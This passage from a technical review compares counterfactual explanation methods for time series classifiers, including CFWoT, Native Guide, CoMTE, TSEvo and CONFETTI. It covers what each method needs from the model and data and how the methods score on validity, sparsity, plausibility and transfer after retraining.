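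- The edit adds the strength to that channel from the chosen time step to the end of the series.
- The reward is 0 if the classifier does not return the target class, and $1 - \lambda\, d(x,x')$ if it does, where $d$ is a weighted L1 distance and $\lambda = 0.001$.

The policy chooses only three numbers at a time, however many channels and steps the series has. An episode ends when the edited series reaches the target class or after 100 edits. The policy network then updates its weights so that the actions that led to a reward become more likely. After 100 episodes, CFWoT returns the closest valid series it has found.

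The reward is designed to penalise distance only when the class has changed. If it also penalised distance for failed edits, the policy could get the highest reward by barely editing the series.

In the toy example, one action can add 1.1 from step 3 onwards:

$$x' = (0,0,2.1,2.1,2.1,1.1,1.1,1.1)$$

The classifier returns B with a probability of 0.57. The L1 distance is 6.6, so the reward is 0.993. Lowering steps 6 to 8 by 1.1 and then adding 1.1 from step 3 would give the plateau $(0,0,2.1,2.1,2.1,0,0,0)$ at half the distance. But CFWoT discounts rewards by 1% for each extra edit, so the return for this better result would be only 0.987. An extra edit lowers the return about as much as 10 units of L1 distance. The distance therefore has little influence on what the policy learns, and matters mainly when CFWoT selects its final answer.

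An edit that lasts until the end of the series makes sense for a country's health spending, which may rise and stay high, but in a heartbeat recording it would raise every value after the edit begins.

### Features that must not change

CFWoT lets the user sort the channels into actionable, non-actionable and immutable features. The policy can edit actionable features directly. Non-actionable features change only when other edits affect them through causal rules that the user supplies. Immutable features never change, although the classifier may use them. The user can also set an allowed range for a feature, and CFWoT caps or discards any edit outside it.

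Users can express softer preferences by giving each feature a weight in the distance. Sun and colleagues show this on a dataset of yearly national statistics, with a hand-written classifier that predicts high life expectancy if, among other conditions, either GDP per capita or health spending was above average over the last five years. For Albania, CFWoT raised GDP per capita. When they multiplied the weight on GDP by ten, or divided the weight on health spending by ten, it raised health spending instead. Lowering the weights on three irrelevant features did not steer CFWoT towards them, because editing them never earned a reward.

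None of the other methods in this section offers such controls. These controls are most useful when someone could act on the explanation, and less useful for a heartbeat, because no one can choose to change a single voltage.

### Testing CFWoT against methods that have the data

Sun and colleagues ran 45 tests, combining nine multivariate datasets with five classifiers: an LSTM, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and two hand-written rules. The comparison methods, including Native Guide and CoMTE, had access to the training data. The paper's "success rate" is what this report calls validity.

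CFWoT's validity equalled CoMTE's in 27 tests, was lower in 15 and higher in three. In those three, the classifier assigned no training series to the target class, so CoMTE had no series to copy from and failed every time. CFWoT found counterfactuals for 100%, 97% and 54% of the inputs in those tests.

It also failed on most inputs in some settings, explaining only one of 147 with the random forest on Heartbeat and six of 93 with the nearest-neighbour classifier on NATOPS. The policy learns nothing until a random sequence of edits reaches the target class. More attempts helped on Heartbeat, where 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 edits each raised validity to 77%, but that allows up to a million queries for one input.

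On PEMS-SF, a traffic dataset with 963 channels, the reward probably led the policy to avoid the target class. Sun and colleagues intend $\lambda$ to keep the reward positive for every success, but the successful counterfactuals for the LSTM had an average L1 distance of 1,511, which gives a reward of −0.51, lower than the 0 given for failure.

CFWoT's counterfactuals were much closer to the input and changed far fewer values than those of the other methods. For the LSTM on eRing, it changed 31 of 260 values on average at an L1 distance of 55, compared with a distance of 347 for CoMTE. However, the comparison favours CFWoT because CoMTE changed all 260 values there, and every value in most tests on NATOPS, Racket Sports and Basic Motions, so it was returning the complete training series. CoMTE is designed to avoid this, and in the experiments of Ates and colleagues most of its explanations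 contained fewer than three channels. Native Guide's average distances often ran into the trillions, the same fault as in the solar flare test. The results do show that CFWoT gets much closer to the input than a complete training series does.

### What missing training data does to plausibility

Without training series, a method has no information about what real data look like. Sun and colleagues define plausibility as obeying the causal rules, and *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* contrasts this with resemblance to the data. If someone specifies that a hand cannot move without its wrist, the rule can prevent counterfactuals that show this, but such rules cannot make a curve look like a heartbeat.

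The experiments measured resemblance with the Local Outlier Factor. Sun and colleagues compared CFWoT with CoMTE on this score in 27 tests, and CFWoT did worse in 19 and equally well in eight. CoMTE had an advantage because it often returned a complete training series. Still, some of CFWoT's scores are low in absolute terms. On Libras, a dataset of sign-language hand movements, the outlier detector accepted between 6% and 33% of CFWoT's counterfactuals.

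CFWoT can also use the detector during the search and keep only the counterfactuals the detector accepts. The table shows the effect in five of the tests.

| Dataset and classifier | Validity | Share of valid results that are plausible | Validity with the detector in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRing, LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Racket Sports, nearest neighbour | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Libras, random forest | 100% | 13% | 88% |
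| NATOPS, LSTM | 100% | 29% | 40% |
| Heartbeat, nearest neighbour | 72% | 31% | 26% |

On Libras, the search had already been finding plausible counterfactuals, but CFWoT had discarded them in favour of closer ones. Keeping them raised the average L1 distance only from 50 to 61. On NATOPS, the search rarely found a plausible counterfactual, so most inputs were left without an explanation.

The detector has to learn from real series, so this option brings back the need for data that CFWoT was designed to remove. A smaller dependence on data remains even without the detector, because Sun and colleagues standardised every continuous feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which requires statistics from a dataset. They suggest that a user without a dataset could set the feature weights from knowledge of typical ranges, but they did not test this.

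## What each method needs from the model and the data

The choice of method depends on how much of the model and data is available. A remote service may return only a class label, or the complete network may be available without the patient records used to train it. The table lists what each method requires, judged by the steps of its algorithm.

In the second column, "labels" means the method needs only the class label. Under training series, "each time" means the method uses stored series for every explanation, and "beforehand" means it uses them once, to train a network or compute statistics. In the last column, "no" means the published version handles only univariate series or was tested only on them.

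| Method | Output used | Gradients | Activations | Training series | Trained autoencoder or generator | Several channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Guide, activation map | labels | no | yes | each time | no | no |
| Native Guide, largest difference | labels | no | no | each time | no | yes |
| Native Guide, blending | probabilities | no | no | each time | no | yes |
| CoMTE | probabilities | no | no | each time | no | yes |
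| AB-CF | probabilities | no | no | each time | no | yes |
| DiscoX | labels | no | no | each time | no | yes |
| Wachter method with Adam | probabilities | yes | no | only for MAD weights | no | yes |
| TimeX | probabilities | yes | no | beforehand | no | no |
| Info-CELS, M-CELS | probabilities | yes | no | each time | no | M-CELS only |
| Soft-DTW method | probabilities | yes | no | each time | no | yes |
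| LatentCF++ | probabilities | yes | no | beforehand | autoencoder | no |
| Glacier | probabilities | yes | no | optional without autoencoder | optional | no |
| LASTS | labels | no | no | beforehand | autoencoder | yes |
| CELT | labels or probabilities | no | no | beforehand | learned latent space | no |
| Policy learning | labels | no | no | beforehand | autoencoder | no |
| TSEvo | probabilities | no | no | each time | no | yes |
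| Sub-SpaCE | probabilities | depends on attribution | depends on attribution | each time | autoencoder | no |
| Multi-SpaCE | probabilities | no | no | each time | autoencoder | yes |
| TX-Gen | probabilities | no | no | each time | no | no |
| CONFETTI | probabilities | no | optional | each time | no | yes |
| SETS | labels | no | no | each time | no | yes |
| Time-CF | labels | no | no | beforehand | generator | no |
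| MASCOTS | labels | no | no | beforehand | no, but a surrogate | yes |
| CFWoT | labels | no | no | no | no | yes |

CFWoT is the only method in the table that needs nothing but the input and the classifier's labels.

### Native Guide and its activation map

Delaney and colleagues present Native Guide as a model-agnostic technique for black-box time series classifiers, but the version they tested uses the class activation map. Kan and colleagues point out that this version needs the model's weights. They left it out of their tests on a multilayer perceptron because that network has no convolutions and so no class activation map.

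Delaney and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote, noting that SHAP can also generate the importance weights. SHAP scores a time step by how much the classifier's output changes when that step's real value replaces a filler value, averaged over many combinations of the other steps. It needs only outputs, so it works without access to the model's internals, but it has to run the classifier many times.

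Exact SHAP weights for a heartbeat of 96 steps would require $2^{96}$ combinations, so software samples them and estimates the weights. The values that replace omitted steps usually come from other series, and the resulting mixtures can look unlike any real recording. Delaney and colleagues cite concerns that small perturbations can change the explanations from SHAP and LIME, a related method, but also cite one comparison in which SHAP was fairly robust across networks and LIME did poorly on every dataset.

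Poor weights can make the window larger than necessary, but they cannot make the result invalid, because the window can still grow to cover the whole neighbour. If sampling error in the toy example makes step 6 look most important, followed by steps 5 and 4, the window grows to cover steps 4 to 6 and gives $(0,0,1,3,3,1,0,0)$. This changes three points at an L1 distance of 5, whereas the right weights change two points at a distance of 4.

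No published result shows how Native Guide performs with SHAP weights. Delaney and colleagues mention counterfactuals for MR-SEQL, which fits a linear model to symbolic features, but don't report them. Those counterfactuals may have relied on the classifier's internals too, because MR-SEQL's importance weights can come directly from the linear model's coefficients.

Of the four versions of Native Guide in tscf-eval, only one needs an importance function. The other three use only the model's predictions, so they are model-agnostic. However, the main evidence for Native Guide's plausibility comes from the version that is not model-agnostic.

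### Other uses of the label

Wang and colleagues call Glacier model-agnostic in the same loose sense as *M-CELS*, meaning that it works with any differentiable classifier. This helps someone who has the network and wants to change its architecture later, but not someone who can only query it.

Refoyo and Luengo call Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE model-agnostic. Apart from Sub-SpaCE's attribution step, this accurately describes what the methods need from the classifier, but it doesn't cover what they need from the data. Both need a neighbour for every input and an autoencoder to score plausibility. The autoencoder is easier to drop because it isn't used to build the candidates. Without it, Multi-SpaCE could still search for masks using its other three objectives, but nothing would penalise an implausible counterfactual, such as a heartbeat with two peaks.

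### The best classifiers often have no usable gradient

The difference between "any classifier" and "any differentiable classifier" matters because the most accurate classifiers are not all neural networks. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2024) compared recent classifiers on 112 UCR datasets and 30 new ones, and found that MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTE 2.0 were significantly more accurate than the others, including the deep networks. *Time series classification*, a 2026 test by the consultancy AIMultiple, found the same families in the lead.

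ROCKET loses part of the gradient. It slides thousands of random filters along the series and keeps two numbers from each: the largest output and the share of outputs above zero. On the toy input $x=(0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0)$, the filter $(-1,0,1)$ gives the outputs $(1,1,0,-1,-1,0)$, and two of the six are positive. Raising step 4 from 1 to 1.1 changes the outputs to $(1,1.1,0,-1.1,-1,0)$. The largest output rises, but the share stays at two in six, so its derivative is zero. A gradient through ROCKET therefore misses part of what the classifier uses. Hydra has the same problem because it counts which filters match best, and so does HIVE-COTE 2.0 because it includes forests of decision trees.

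*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* motivates its soft-DTW method by noting that the decisions of accurate classifiers such as ROCKET, InceptionTime and HIVE-COTE are hard to interpret. The method uses a gradient search, so of these three it could directly explain only InceptionTime, which is a neural network.

Most of the published evidence lacks tests on classifiers other than neural networks. Kan and colleagues selected counterfactual methods that support PyTorch, a neural network package, and used them on three neural networks. The only evidence for MultiROCKET+Hydra is one heartbeat that Płudowski and colleagues explained with MASCOTS. None of the experiments described so far used HIVE-COTE 2.0.

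### Finite differences

The most direct substitute for a missing gradient is to change one time step slightly and see how the probability responds:

$$\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial x_t} \approx \frac{f_B(x+\varepsilon e_t)-f_B(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $e_t$ is 1 at step $t$ and 0 elsewhere. One call gives $f_B(x)$ and each time step needs one more, so a single optimisation step costs $T+1$ calls. That is 9 for the toy series and 501 for a series of 500 points. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate at step 4 of the toy input is 0.0473, and the true derivative is 0.0452. Central differences, which also lower each value by $\varepsilon$, are accurate to four decimals here but need $2T$ calls.

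The original Glacier code gets exact gradients from TensorFlow, a neural network package. tscf-eval instead estimates them by central differences on a random subset of the points. For a series of 500 points, it samples 250 by default, or 50 if the classifier uses a slow transformation such as ROCKET's. Each sampled point takes two classifier calls, so each optimisation step takes 500 or 100 calls.

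Finite differences cannot help when the classifier's output is constant near the input. tscf-eval sets $\varepsilon$ to about 1% of the data's typical standard deviation. If a decision tree has no threshold that close to the input, every difference is zero and the search still returns the input unchanged. The software warns users of tree-based classifiers about this and suggests CoMTE or Native Guide.

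Rounding can have the same effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the toy probability rises from 0.0474 to 0.0479, and a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.05 both times. Temperature scaling helps with very confident classifiers, but tscf-eval needs the classifier's raw decision scores to calibrate it, and a remote service may not return them.

These versions also differ somewhat from the published methods. tscf-eval's Glacier has no autoencoder, and it rescales the prediction and distance gradients to the same length before weighting them, because the distance gradient, at about 0.04, would otherwise outweigh a prediction gradient of about 0.0001. The algorithm notes in tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.latent_cf* include a decoding step for use with an autoencoder, but the class has no setting for supplying one. Its LatentCF++ therefore searches the series directly,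 so a benchmark that uses it does not test searching in a latent space.

Delaney and colleagues optimised wCF with Nelder-Mead, which keeps $T+1$ candidate series and repeatedly moves the worst one towards or past the others. With an unweighted distance, this version of wCF needs only the model's probabilities, not gradients or training series. Nelder-Mead usually starts from candidates that each change a single time step, which might partly explain the erratic spikes in Delaney and colleagues' wCF results.

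### Surrogate models and learned critics

A surrogate is a differentiable model trained to imitate the classifier's outputs. Any gradient method can search against the surrogate, but the user must check the result with the real classifier, because a search for the closest counterfactual stops just past the surrogate's boundary, where small errors in the surrogate matter most. If a surrogate of the toy classifier put the boundary at a sum of 5.8 instead of 6, the search would stop just above 5.8 and the real classifier would still return A. Aiming for a higher target-class probability leaves some room for error but requires a larger change.

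*GALACTIC* (2026) explains why a clustering algorithm put a series in one group and not another, so there is no classifier to check counterfactuals against. In its nearest-neighbour baseline, a counterfactual succeeds if a surrogate model of the clustering assigns it to the target cluster. Validity then measures agreement with the surrogate, so it is only as meaningful as the surrogate's match to the clustering.

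The policy method of Li and colleagues uses a learned critic, which predicts whether a proposed edit will reach the target class. The critic is trained on the candidates that the search produces, which are the series it must predict accurately, whereas a surrogate is usually trained on existing series.

The critic cannot learn without some early successes. If every random edit fails, all the rewards are 0 and the critic has no slope for the policy to follow. Its slope is also unreliable in regions the search has never visited.

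### When the training records cannot be shared

Methods that do not need gradients often need more data. *Counterfactual explanations via locally guided sequential algorithmic recourse*, which is not specific to time series, describes the same trade-off. Data-driven methods mostly produce feasible changes, but they need the whole training set, which compromises privacy and secrecy. Gradient methods cannot guarantee feasible changes.

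Many methods said to need training series can use similar series instead. A method that copies from a nearest unlike neighbour needs such series and the classes that the classifier assigns to them. A hospital that buys a closed heartbeat classifier can therefore use its own recordings, even without diagnoses, and Native Guide's guarantee still holds. The explanations will reflect that hospital's patients and equipment instead of the vendor's.

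Where the table says "beforehand", the owner of the records can also do the training and share only the result. For the policy method, the recipient would need the encoder, the decoder, the actor network and a classifier to query. This exposes less of the data, but a decoder trained on a few dozen heartbeats may still reproduce some of them almost exactly. Li and colleagues did not test how much of the training data someone could recover from their networks.

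Some methods can use summary statistics instead of records. The Wachter method's weighted distance needs one median absolute deviation per time step, and TSEvo's Gaussian mutation needs a mean and a standard deviation. A data owner might release these figures but not individual heartbeats, although statistics from very small datasets can still reveal something about individuals. The statistics keep each value within a typical range but don't capture which values occur together.

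## Validity, proximity and sparsity measured side by side

Most of the figures so far come from papers that propose a method and compare it with a few older ones. A fairer comparison would test many methods on the same classifiers and data. The most recent attempt is the 2026 review *Counterfactual explanation bake-off*, in which Li et al. group the methods for univariate series by their underlying principle and score them on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. They found that no current method achieves all four at once.

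Kan and colleagues had already reached that conclusion in a benchmark that also covers multivariate series. They compared Native Guide, CoMTE, SETS, TSEvo and wCF, with the unmodified nearest unlike neighbour as a baseline. They used 20 UCR datasets, which span all nine of the archive's categories, and ten UEA datasets, and their classifiers were a fully convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a single InceptionTime network. Kan and colleagues favoured univariate datasets on which classifiers do well and trained each network up to five times to get a good one, so their results may not hold for a poor classifier.

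Two further comparisons come from papers that each propose one of the methods compared. Refoyo and Luengo tested Multi-SpaCE on datasets that included 15 univariate ones. Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested CONFETTI on seven UEA datasets with a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a residual network (ResNet). They compared it with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo, but left out AB-CF because its code is not public.

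### Validity

Schlegel and Seidl argue that validity rarely separates the methods, because many papers report success rates near 100%. This is less true when someone other than the inventor tests a method. The table shows the share of outputs that changed the class, and a dash means the study did not test that method.

| Method | Kan and colleagues, univariate | Kan and colleagues, multivariate | Paredes Cetina and colleagues, FCN | Paredes Cetina and colleagues, ResNet |
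|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Native Guide | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| CoMTE | – | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| TSEvo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SETS | below 1 | few valid on some datasets | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| wCF | below 1 | excluded | – | – |
| CONFETTI | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Native Guide and CONFETTI have perfect validity scores because their algorithms can fall back on the complete neighbour. Kan and colleagues also credit TSEvo's perfect score to its design, but its algorithm doesn't guarantee a change of class, so that score is an experimental result. CoMTE can fall back on a complete distractor, so its scores of 0.91 to 0.93 in the CONFETTI tests are odd. Paredes Cetina and colleagues gave it one distractor, 100 attempts and 100 iterations, and had to fix a bug in the library's version before running it. The shortfall probably comes from the software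 or these settings.

SETS discards shapelets that occur in several classes. On Computers, a dataset of electricity readings, Kan and colleagues found that this left some classes with no shapelets, so every attempt to produce a counterfactual in those classes failed. When a series has several channels, SETS divides its mining time equally among them, so each channel gets less time and yields poorer shapelets.

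wCF fails for a different reason: its optimiser stops after 500 iterations whether or not the class has changed. Kan and colleagues had raised the starting weight on the prediction loss from 0.1 to 10 because the default rarely produced a valid result. Even so, wCF hit the limit on almost every dataset, though less often with the two convolutional networks than with the multilayer perceptron.

Glacier's validity varies most. In Refoyo and Luengo's comparison, it ranged from 0.06 to 1.0 on the eight univariate datasets for which it has results, while Native Guide and Multi-SpaCE reached 1.0 on all 15. Wang and colleagues had reported that Glacier's validity was comparable to the best competitor's, but they used a different network and more training data, which could account for part of the gap. But Glacier also did badly in the soft-DTW and MASCOTS experiments, so its poor results are not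 limited to Refoyo and Luengo's tests.

### Distances that count only the successes

On ECG200, Refoyo and Luengo report an average L2 distance of 0.42 for Glacier, which suggests that its counterfactuals stay close to the original heartbeats. However, the average covers only the 17% of Glacier's outputs that changed the class. The test set has 100 heartbeats, so if Refoyo and Luengo explained all of them, the average is based on 17.

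Those 17 are probably easy inputs, close to the decision boundary, and the worked example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose four inputs are shaped like $x$ but have plateaus of height 1.8, 1.4, 1 and 0.6. The classifier returns B once the plateau passes 2, so their closest counterfactuals lie at L2 distances of 0.35, 1.04, 1.73 and 2.42. A method that finds all four has an average distance of 1.39.

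Suppose a second method raises the plateau 1.5 times as far as necessary and fails on any input whose plateau must rise by more than 0.5. It succeeds only on the first input, at a distance of 0.52. Its average distance is less than half the first method's, even though its distance on that input is larger and it failed on the other three.

Including the failures in the average, as the soft-DTW comparison did, is no better than excluding them. On multivariate data, Kan and colleagues ranked SETS first on L1 and L2 distance, although it ranked near the bottom on univariate data. They attribute the change to SETS making only limited edits and producing few valid results.

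It helps to choose test series by the classifier's confidence, so that a benchmark includes inputs both near the decision boundary and far from it. TSCFEval, the evaluation framework behind the tscf-eval package, can do this. It was presented at a 2026 conference as a way to consolidate evaluation practices that differ from paper to paper.

### Proximity

Kan and colleagues report average ranks instead of average distances, which stops datasets with long series or large values from dominating. The table summarises their univariate results. Native Guide does not run on the multilayer perceptron, so its rankings cover only the two convolutional networks.

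| Score | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 distance | wCF, then Native Guide | SETS, nearest unlike neighbour |
| L-infinity distance | Native Guide; on the perceptron, the nearest unlike neighbour | SETS |
| Share of visibly changed points | wCF, then TSEvo | SETS |
| Not depending on invisible changes | nearest unlike neighbour, SETS | wCF, TSEvo |
| Number of changed segments | Native Guide, nearest unlike neighbour | wCF, TSEvo |
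| Plausibility, by distance inside the network | nearest unlike neighbour, then Native Guide | TSEvo |

wCF wins on L1 and L2 because its loss contains little besides the L1 distance and the prediction. Native Guide's second place is more surprising, since it can only copy values and tends to overshoot. The windows it needs must usually be short.

On the perceptron, replacing the whole series with another recording gave a lower L-infinity distance (the largest change at any single point) than any of the methods designed to change less. Kan and colleagues take this to mean that the other methods make abrupt jumps, though most differences in L-infinity distance were not statistically significant.

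On multivariate data, Kan and colleagues dropped wCF because it exceeded their time limit on six of the initial 13 datasets. TSEvo did well on L1 and L2. CoMTE did poorly, as one would expect from a method that swaps whole channels.

In the CONFETTI comparison, the average L1 distance with the FCN was 112 for CONFETTI at its default settings, 284 for CoMTE, 924 for SETS and 955 for TSEvo. These averages mix datasets with different numbers of values and different units, so their size means little. The ranking is more reliable, because Paredes Cetina and colleagues placed one method above another only if it won on every dataset and a paired statistical test confirmed the difference. Under this rule, CONFETTI and CoMTE share first place on validity despite scores of 1.00 and 0.93.

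CONFETTI outperforms CoMTE because it can copy a single value from a training series, whereas CoMTE must copy an entire channel.

### Sparsity

Which family of methods is sparsest depends on whether changes too small to see are counted. In Schlegel and Seidl's experiments, evolutionary methods altered as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could alter more than 70% of the points, mostly by very small amounts. With the threshold that Kan and colleagues apply, the order reverses, and the optimisation method wCF is slightly sparser than the evolutionary method TSEvo. wCF often shows fewer changes on a plot, but both methods did badly on the test of whether their results depend on changes too small to see.

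CONFETTI's results use the plain count of changed values. The table gives the share of values left unchanged, averaged over the two networks, so higher is better. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to target-class probability relative to sparsity.

| Dataset | Channels | CoMTE | TSEvo | CONFETTI, α = 0 | CONFETTI, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 9 | 0.731 | 0.002 | 0.926 | 0.912 |
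| BasicMotions | 6 | 0.486 | 0.003 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| ERing | 4 | 0.681 | 0.029 | 0.913 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | 3 | 0.461 | 0.011 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Libras | 2 | 0.247 | 0.033 | 0.850 | 0.794 |
| NATOPS | 24 | 0.719 | 0.001 | 0.880 | 0.861 |
| RacketSports | 6 | 0.562 | 0.012 | 0.942 | 0.912 |

CoMTE swaps whole channels, so its sparsity scores can be converted into the number of channels changed. On NATOPS, it changed 28% of the values, or nearly seven of the 24 channels on average. On ArticularyWordRecognition, it changed between two and three of nine. The method has little to offer on data with only two channels, such as Libras. Swapping one channel there leaves half of the values unchanged and swapping both leaves none, so an average of 0.247 unchanged means that at least half of the outputs replaced both channels and were copies of training series.

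The comparison is close to a best case for CONFETTI because the sparsity count is exactly one of its objectives. But TSEvo minimises the same count, and CoMTE limits the number of channels it changes. The gap between 0.85 for CONFETTI and 0.56 for CoMTE is plausible given how each method copies values.

CONFETTI produced more convincing counterfactuals with surprisingly little loss of sparsity or proximity. When Paredes Cetina and colleagues raised $\theta$, the lowest acceptable target-class probability, from 0.51 to 0.95 on the FCN, the average probability shifted away from the original class rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The unchanged share of the series fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. The L1 distance rose by 31% on the FCN and by 15% on the ResNet.

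The longer version of the paper also tests CONFETTI without activation maps, as it would have to run on classifiers that lack them. Paredes Cetina and colleagues found that the share of the series left unchanged fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the FCN and from 0.84 to 0.80 on the ResNet, and neither drop was statistically significant. Every counterfactual it returned still changed the class. But the L1 distance grew by 36% on one network and 52% on the other, and on the FCN the search found no counterfactual for 0.6% of inputs. They conclude that CONFETTI works as a model-agnostic method. The evidence is encouraging, but both networks are convolutional, and a forest of decision trees might behave differently.

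### Why the results for TSEvo disagree

The benchmarks contradict each other on TSEvo. Kan and colleagues found it always valid and among the sparsest methods, whereas Paredes Cetina and colleagues found it valid for about 80% of inputs, with 99% of the values changed. Both studies used the TSInterpret implementation and an FCN classifier. Five of the seven CONFETTI datasets are also among the ten multivariate datasets for which Kan and colleagues report results. The data and the classifier are therefore unlikely to explain a difference this large.

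The two studies gave TSEvo different search budgets. Paredes Cetina and colleagues capped it at 100 generations, which is also the default in tscf-eval. Kan and colleagues kept default settings unless they stated otherwise, and FZI's default is 500 generations. A short search could well explain some failures to change the class.

Searches running out of time do not explain TSEvo's low sparsity. TSEvo starts from copies of the input and penalises every change, so a search that ran out of time should often return something close to the input. About 20% of the outputs stayed in the original class. If these failures had been unchanged inputs, the average share of unchanged values would have been at least 0.20. It was 0.01, so the failed outputs must also have changed almost every value.

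The papers' different rules for counting changes do not explain the discrepancy either. Kan and colleagues ignore tiny changes, while Paredes Cetina and colleagues count them, so rounding errors alone could make a series look wholly changed in the CONFETTI table. But rounding errors would not produce an L1 distance more than three times CoMTE's.

The choice of target class is also unlikely to explain the difference. Kan and colleagues always aimed for the second most probable class, which is also TSEvo's default. The CONFETTI paper mentions no target for TSEvo and counts a change to any class as a success, which is easier to achieve than a change to a specific class.

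The results for SETS are a better clue. In Kan and colleagues' multivariate tests, SETS ranked among the sparsest methods, though probably because it failed so often. But in the CONFETTI tests, it left only 2% of the values unchanged. SETS and TSEvo work quite differently, and they share little here except the library and the way the researchers called it.

In these tests, TSEvo's validity of 0.80 and SETS's 0.77 are about what unrelated series would achieve. If an output were unrelated to the input and the classifier assigned it to one of the dataset's $k$ classes at random, it would be valid with probability $1-1/k$, since any class other than the original counts as a success. The seven datasets have 25, 4, 6, 4, 15, 6 and 4 classes, in the order of the table, so this probability averages 0.83.

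This suggests, but does not prove, that something went wrong in connecting the library to the evaluation. TSInterpret needs several settings that match the user's network. For TSEvo, FZI lists the software the network runs on (PyTorch by default), the order of the time and channel axes, and a reference set with its labels. Paredes Cetina and colleagues used Keras, so the default axis order fits their data, but the software setting needed changing. Wrong axes could scramble the output, and wrong reference labels could let the search copy from series of any class. The plotted example in the CONFETTI paper fits wrong labels better, because TSEvo's curve there largely follows another training series.

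Other evidence favours Kan and colleagues. In Höllig's tests, TSEvo with its default mutation changed at most 38% of the points on any dataset, compared with 99% in the CONFETTI tests. Until someone reruns both set-ups with the same settings, CONFETTI's advantage over TSEvo and SETS is doubtful. Its advantage over CoMTE is more reliable.

### Plausibility, in scores and in plots

Paredes Cetina and colleagues measure plausibility by finding the five nearest neighbours of each counterfactual under DTW and scoring how many of them belong to the counterfactual's class. Every method scored 0.99 on both networks, including TSEvo and SETS with their very large distances, so the score cannot separate good methods from bad ones. The published formula also subtracts the share of agreeing neighbours from 1, which reverses the score's stated meaning. Either the formula contains a misprint or a score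 of 0.99 means that almost none of the neighbours belong to the counterfactual's class.

Kan and colleagues use the distance inside the network, which discriminates better. The nearest unlike neighbour ranked first throughout because it is a real recording. Native Guide and CoMTE, which both combine two real recordings, came next. wCF came just behind Native Guide on the FCN but did worse on the other two networks.

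Two of their plotted cases show what lies behind the ranks. The first is a GunPoint series:

- wCF put a small zigzag into the falling edge. Only two points visibly changed, but no training series has a jagged edge there.
- Native Guide replaced the whole peak. The distance was larger, but the curve remained smooth.
- TSEvo added a small bump to the falling edge and a sudden change near step 110, as if the actor had jerked the hand away and back.
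- SETS inserted a dip that should have been easy to interpret, but rescaled it badly, which left a gap near step 135.

wCF has the best distances in this case, and Native Guide's curve is the one a person could have produced.

The second case comes from the Chinatown dataset, which holds hourly pedestrian counts from a street in Melbourne and separates weekdays from weekends. Native Guide replaced the hours from midnight to four o'clock, which gives the simple explanation that more people are out after midnight at weekends. SETS changed the hours from one to ten, and the explanation is similar. Its shapelets fit well here because every series starts at the same hour. TSEvo altered the hours after midnight and also everything from noon until late evening. wCF produced a sudden crowd at seven in the evening, which no training series contains. An engineer can learn from this that the network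 reacts to that hour, but can learn little about weekends.

### Does a counterfactual survive retraining?

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with slightly different decision boundaries if their random starting weights differ, so a counterfactual that just crosses one boundary may not cross the other. Kan and colleagues tested this by training a second FCN from scratch and giving it the counterfactuals made for the first. They used four two-class datasets on which both networks were more than 90% accurate, and only inputs that both classified correctly.

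The table gives the share of inputs whose counterfactual was valid on both networks. The figure in brackets excludes inputs for which the method failed on the first network, and appears only where it differs from the main figure.

| Method | GunPoint | PowerCons | Strawberry | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| Native Guide | 0.816 | 0.571 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
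| SETS | 0.721 (0.883) | 0.255 (0.672) | 0.536 (0.638) | 0.551 (0.997) |
| TSEvo | 0.578 | 0.238 | 0.471 | 0.796 |
| wCF | 0.544 (0.559) | 0.056 (0.068) | 0.299 (0.311) | 0.439 (0.683) |

On GunPoint, 82% of Native Guide's counterfactuals still worked on the second network, compared with 54% of wCF's. On PowerCons, a set of household power readings, only about one in eighteen of wCF's counterfactuals still worked. Kan and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals from wCF and TSEvo hardly carry over to other classifiers. This conclusion is fair for PowerCons but too strong for TSEvo on Wafer, where 80% still worked.

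The validity on the first network is the first figure divided by the bracketed one. It was about 0.97 for wCF on GunPoint and 0.64 on Wafer, but only 0.38 for SETS on PowerCons. When SETS succeeds, its counterfactuals therefore transfer best among the constructed ones on GunPoint, PowerCons and Wafer, but it succeeds too rarely to rank first in the table.

The worked example shows why overshooting helps. Suppose a retrained classifier assigns class B only when the sum of steps 3 to 5 exceeds 6.5, instead of 6. The plateau $u$, whose sum is 6.3, falls back into class A, while Native Guide's result, at 7, and the neighbour, at 9, stay in class B. The extra distance that counted against Native Guide in the proximity scores keeps its counterfactual valid after retraining.

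Part of wCF's weakness comes from the settings. Kan and colleagues stopped every method at a target probability of 0.5, which leaves an optimiser's result right at the decision boundary. With a stricter target, more of wCF's counterfactuals would probably remain valid on the second network. CONFETTI's experiments suggest that the resulting increase in distance from the original series could be modest, at least for a method that copies values. Neither study tested wCF with a stricter target.

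Poor transfer matters little to an engineer checking one network, but a cardiologist who reads an explanation as information about heartbeats should worry if retraining would overturn it. The test also covers only a mild change, because both networks had the same architecture. Switching from a convolutional network to a different type of classifier would presumably invalidate more counterfactuals.

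### No human readers

All the scores compared above come from formulas, and neither Kan and colleagues nor Paredes Cetina and colleagues asked anyone to read a counterfactual. Kan and colleagues come closest to considering the reader, with their threshold for visible changes, but they call their rule that a viewer overlooks short gaps an assumption.

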